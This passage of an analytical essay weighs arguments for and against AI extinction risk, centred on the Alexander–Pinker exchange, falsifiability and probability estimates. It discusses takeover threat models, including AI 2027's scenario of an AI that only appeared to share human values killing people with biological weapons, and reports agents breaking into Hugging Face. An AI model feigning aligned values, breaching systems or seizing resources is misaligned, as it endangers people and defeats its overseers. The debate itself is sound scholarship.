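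Yudkowsky explained the drawback of this immunity in a 2007 essay. If a result would make a theory more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely, at least slightly. So anyone who cites the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence for the book's argument has to accept that a year without such incidents would have been evidence against it. Likewise, critics who dismiss the break-in as an ordinary engineering failure can't treat good behaviour as evidence that all is well.

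One defender on the forum thought it was unfair to demand empirical evidence, and accused Barnett and colleagues of what Yudkowsky calls logical rudeness, a breach of the rules of fair argument. He has a point, because people sometimes have to reason about disasters that are too dangerous to test. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. But they used reaction rates and physical laws that others had measured. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training shapes a machine's goals, so an argument from first principles deserves much less trust here.

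In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) makes the more familiar complaint that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a "daisy chain" of thought experiments instead. This is a fair reply to the claim that extinction is 99.5% likely, but it has less force against an estimate of 5%. A 5% chance would still justify a great deal of precaution, just as people insure their houses against much less likely events.

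The book does make some claims that researchers can test before anyone builds a superintelligence. If training gives machines preferences far from the intended ones, researchers who look inside models or put them in unfamiliar situations should keep finding such preferences, and light retraining shouldn't permanently remove them. Experiments on emergent misalignment have so far produced mixed results on both points. Defenders could answer much of the charge by saying in advance which results would surprise them.

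### Criticism of the people who worry

In September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that his employers had been "gambling with our lives". A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC's Newsnight that this was "not unreasonable".

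In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that so few people asked where these claims came from, and that journalists assumed AI's makers must know best. In his view, the industry has encouraged and come to believe a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He argued that saying AI may kill us flatters its makers as much as saying it will save us, because both imply that it is immensely powerful. James O'Sullivan made a related political case in the magazine Noema, arguing that the idea of superintelligence helps AI companies keep their power.

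This criticism explains why people might believe something whether or not it is true. It bears on the truth only where somebody relies on the believers' authority. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate of the danger. She thinks insiders would issue warnings like Coxon's 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, since AI companies attract people who already worry about it. Hearing the warnings should raise her estimate to about 9.5%. If she decides that insiders would issue them equally often either way, her estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall, because the warnings would not be evidence for or against the danger.

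Ball is therefore right that an employee's word shouldn't settle the matter. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds a good reason to discount it, since most of these insiders know very little about the fields where they expect disaster to arise. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how a pandemic would spread or how an army would respond. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating how soon AI could do such things, but still called his account disconcerting and plausible.

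None of this addresses the six steps. Self-interest also poorly explains the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to shut the industry down. It would better explain the views of Barnett and colleagues, whose company depends on AI progress, but that motive wouldn't weaken their point about falsifiability.

Critics often combine the two kinds of criticism. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, says that the extinction scenario is familiar because it is a stock theme of science fiction. That is true, but a danger can appear in fiction before it becomes real, as atomic bombs did in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. The article also makes a real argument, that the story becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity", because the AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a universal vaccine. This counts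 against banning AI without considering what it might prevent, but the possible benefit doesn't cancel out the risk, since a vaccine is useful only if it arrives before the virus has killed everyone.

### The open letters

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy and that they are paranoid. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards put-downs, and thought rationalists should bet on verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. He also denied insulting Alexander, whom he admires, and said he attacks ideas, not people. But he still thinks most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

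Pinker has also criticised how his opponents think, which invites readers to dismiss whatever they say next. In the letter that Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2023, he wrote that people who fear extinction share a "bad epistemic habit", and many members, with the rationalist community and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Alexander made the dispute personal too. When he replied to Pinker's letter at the end of September, he promised to deal with the arguments first and Pinker's honour second, and called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Alexander had given better advice years earlier, in a passage preserved on Pablo Stafforini's website on a page called *Steven Pinker*. He recommended thinking of Pinker as "a black box" that sometimes produces ideas worth evaluating, and not worrying about whether to respect him.

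According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without enough constraint, but he thinks doom scenarios don't help address them. He thinks the remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

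The second concession is more damaging. From 2015 on, Pinker assumed that engineers would routinely build in safeguards, as they do with table saws. If companies are reckless, he can no longer assume this, and his optimism has to depend on outsiders forcing them to be careful.

### More of what?

Alexander starts with Pinker's complaint that doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, extrapolating from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally a machine that knows everything. Pinker says that every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

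Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point machines will surpass humans. He reminds Pinker that GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two others on a table, and that its successors could. In 2023, Pinker cited models that failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but he sees no reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below the human level.

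This is a good answer to the suggestion that nobody can compare intelligences at all. Mike Brock makes a more precise objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in Notes from the Circus. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. That makes sense only if intelligence can be measured in equal steps, as temperature can. Brock thinks nobody has justified this assumption, and cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test".

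Alexander's claim requires less than Altman's, because to say that GPT-6 beats GPT-3 he only has to rank the models, not measure their intelligence on a scale. But a ranking doesn't show that later models will ever pass a given level, just as each new runner can be faster than the last without anyone running a mile in three minutes. To argue that they will, Alexander relies on the absence of any known barrier at the human level and on the many tests where models have already passed it.

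He applies the same thinking to present systems, which are better than people at some things and worse at others. If they keep improving, he argues, they will eventually surpass people even at what they are relatively bad at. Suppose a skilled person scores 100 at mathematics and at running a company, and a model scores 140 and 60. If the model gains 10 points a year at each, it matches the person at running a company after four years. If it improves at mathematics but stays at 60 in business, because nobody can give it the experience it would need, it never catches up. So the argument requires progress in every ability that matters, and Pinker's point about observation and experiment is a reason to expect some abilities to lag.

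Alexander also appeals to biology, saying that researchers have found something like the general factor of human intelligence in rats and across primate species. He adds that it may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. Some of his examples are weaker than others. The study he cites by MacLean and colleagues, of birds and other animals, tested self-control with two tasks, which is too narrow a basis for a general factor. He also overstates the result of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto when he says that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores "on any benchmark". Their figure is for a set of tests taken together, so the factor could predict one of them well and another badly.

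Alexander's most striking example is that an unreleased OpenAI model "recently solved Navier-Stokes". The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open problem is whether smooth solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. Alexander states the result as fact, but it is a claim OpenAI made about its own model in September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the problem, and won't consider awarding the prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #189* that OpenAI then released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, but he was commenting on the company's announcement, not checking the proofs.

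Even if every proof is correct, Pinker's point about experiments is weakest in mathematics, so the proofs would be much weaker evidence about medicine or war.

The word "power" in Pinker's complaint raises a separate difficulty, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, somebody asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that presidents are powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept their authority, not because they are the best at planning. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doubts that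 a single machine will outwit the world.

This supports Pinker's case against the idea of one all-powerful mind, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because a group of machines might acquire the kind of power Patel describes. One of his readers pointed out that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories with its copies more easily than people can talk.

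### The wish to dominate

Pinker's letter repeats his older objection that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. The best test of this objection is *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a system called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the land around human settlements with factories and solar panels. It then finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

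Consensus-1 kills humans to free up space, not because it enjoys ruling them. To that extent, Pinker's objection doesn't apply, just as it didn't apply to Russell's coffee robot. But the story also requires a machine that values more factories and gives human lives no weight, even after years in which it has cured most diseases and ended poverty. AI 2027 explains this by saying that the machine had only appeared to share human values. The dispute over the third step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about whether training would produce such a machine, and describing its motive as "dominance" or humans as an "impediment" doesn't settle that.

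Pinker's worry about unconstrained agents brings him closer to his opponents than his letter suggests. An agent that damages a company's computers while pursuing some dull task is dangerous even if it has no urge to dominate. Once he accepts this for small harms, his disagreement with Alexander is about whether such an agent could do harm too large for anyone to stop or repair.

### Odds and dates

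Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. He took the title of his opening section, "Really? Really?", from Alexander, who had imagined asking Pinker that after each sentence Pinker had written. Pinker begins with the killing of humanity in *AI 2027* and then notes that *AI 2027* called 2027 the most likely year, which was about six weeks away.

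The joke is slightly unfair. The authors meant the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and they said their median estimates were later. Even in their story, people survive until 2030. But the story is specific enough for events to prove its early stages wrong, a virtue that Barnett and colleagues couldn't find in the book.

Pinker is harder on the probabilities. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five in one post and one in three in another. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) gives Alexander's range as 25–30% and quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". The figures don't come from a record of similar cases, so nobody can check them the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Nor could anyone collect on a bet that extinction will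 happen.

The figures can still be useful for decisions. A government should do much the same thing whether the risk is one in five or one in three, but not if it is one in a million. Pinker's word "preposterous" is also a probability estimate, a very low one, and it has no better track record to support it. Numbers at least make it possible to see how far two people's estimates differ.

Robbins, a literary scholar writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, notes how much the two men agree on. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. She thinks their only real disagreement is about what the machine is, and she sides with Pinker, arguing that a machine that perceives nothing can't form concepts. This revives the old objection about understanding, and the old reply still applies, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face whether or not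 they had concepts.

She does not mention that Alexander and Pinker differ on policy. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that Alexander supports a global pause in AI development but opposes telling companies and countries to stop whether or not their rivals do. Pinker's remedies assume that development will continue under supervision. Supervision by people still learning how these systems work looks inadequate if the chance of extinction is one in five, but a pause would needlessly delay useful medicines if the chance is close to zero. Their disagreement about policy therefore depends mostly on the factual disagreements in the table.

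| | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | | |
| Present dangers | AI agents without enough constraint, cyberattacks and bioterrorism are serious risks | AI is dangerous now and will become more so |
| Regulation | Independent oversight, accountability and human control | Regulation, with better safety research |
| Progress so far | He underestimated language models | Each generation has clearly improved on the last |
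| **Differences about fact** | | |
| Chance of extinction | Most scenarios are preposterous | Between one in five and one in three |
| Future progress | The need for observation and experiment limits every system | No known barrier at the human level |
| What would keep people safe | Careful engineering under supervision | An international agreement to slow or pause development |
| **Differences about concepts** | | |
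| Intelligence | A mechanism suited to some problems and not others | A general ability that can be greater or smaller |
| Source of the danger | Doom scenarios read a drive to dominate into intelligence | A machine can remove people because they are in its way |
| Probability of extinction | A mood with decimal points | A useful summary of a judgement |
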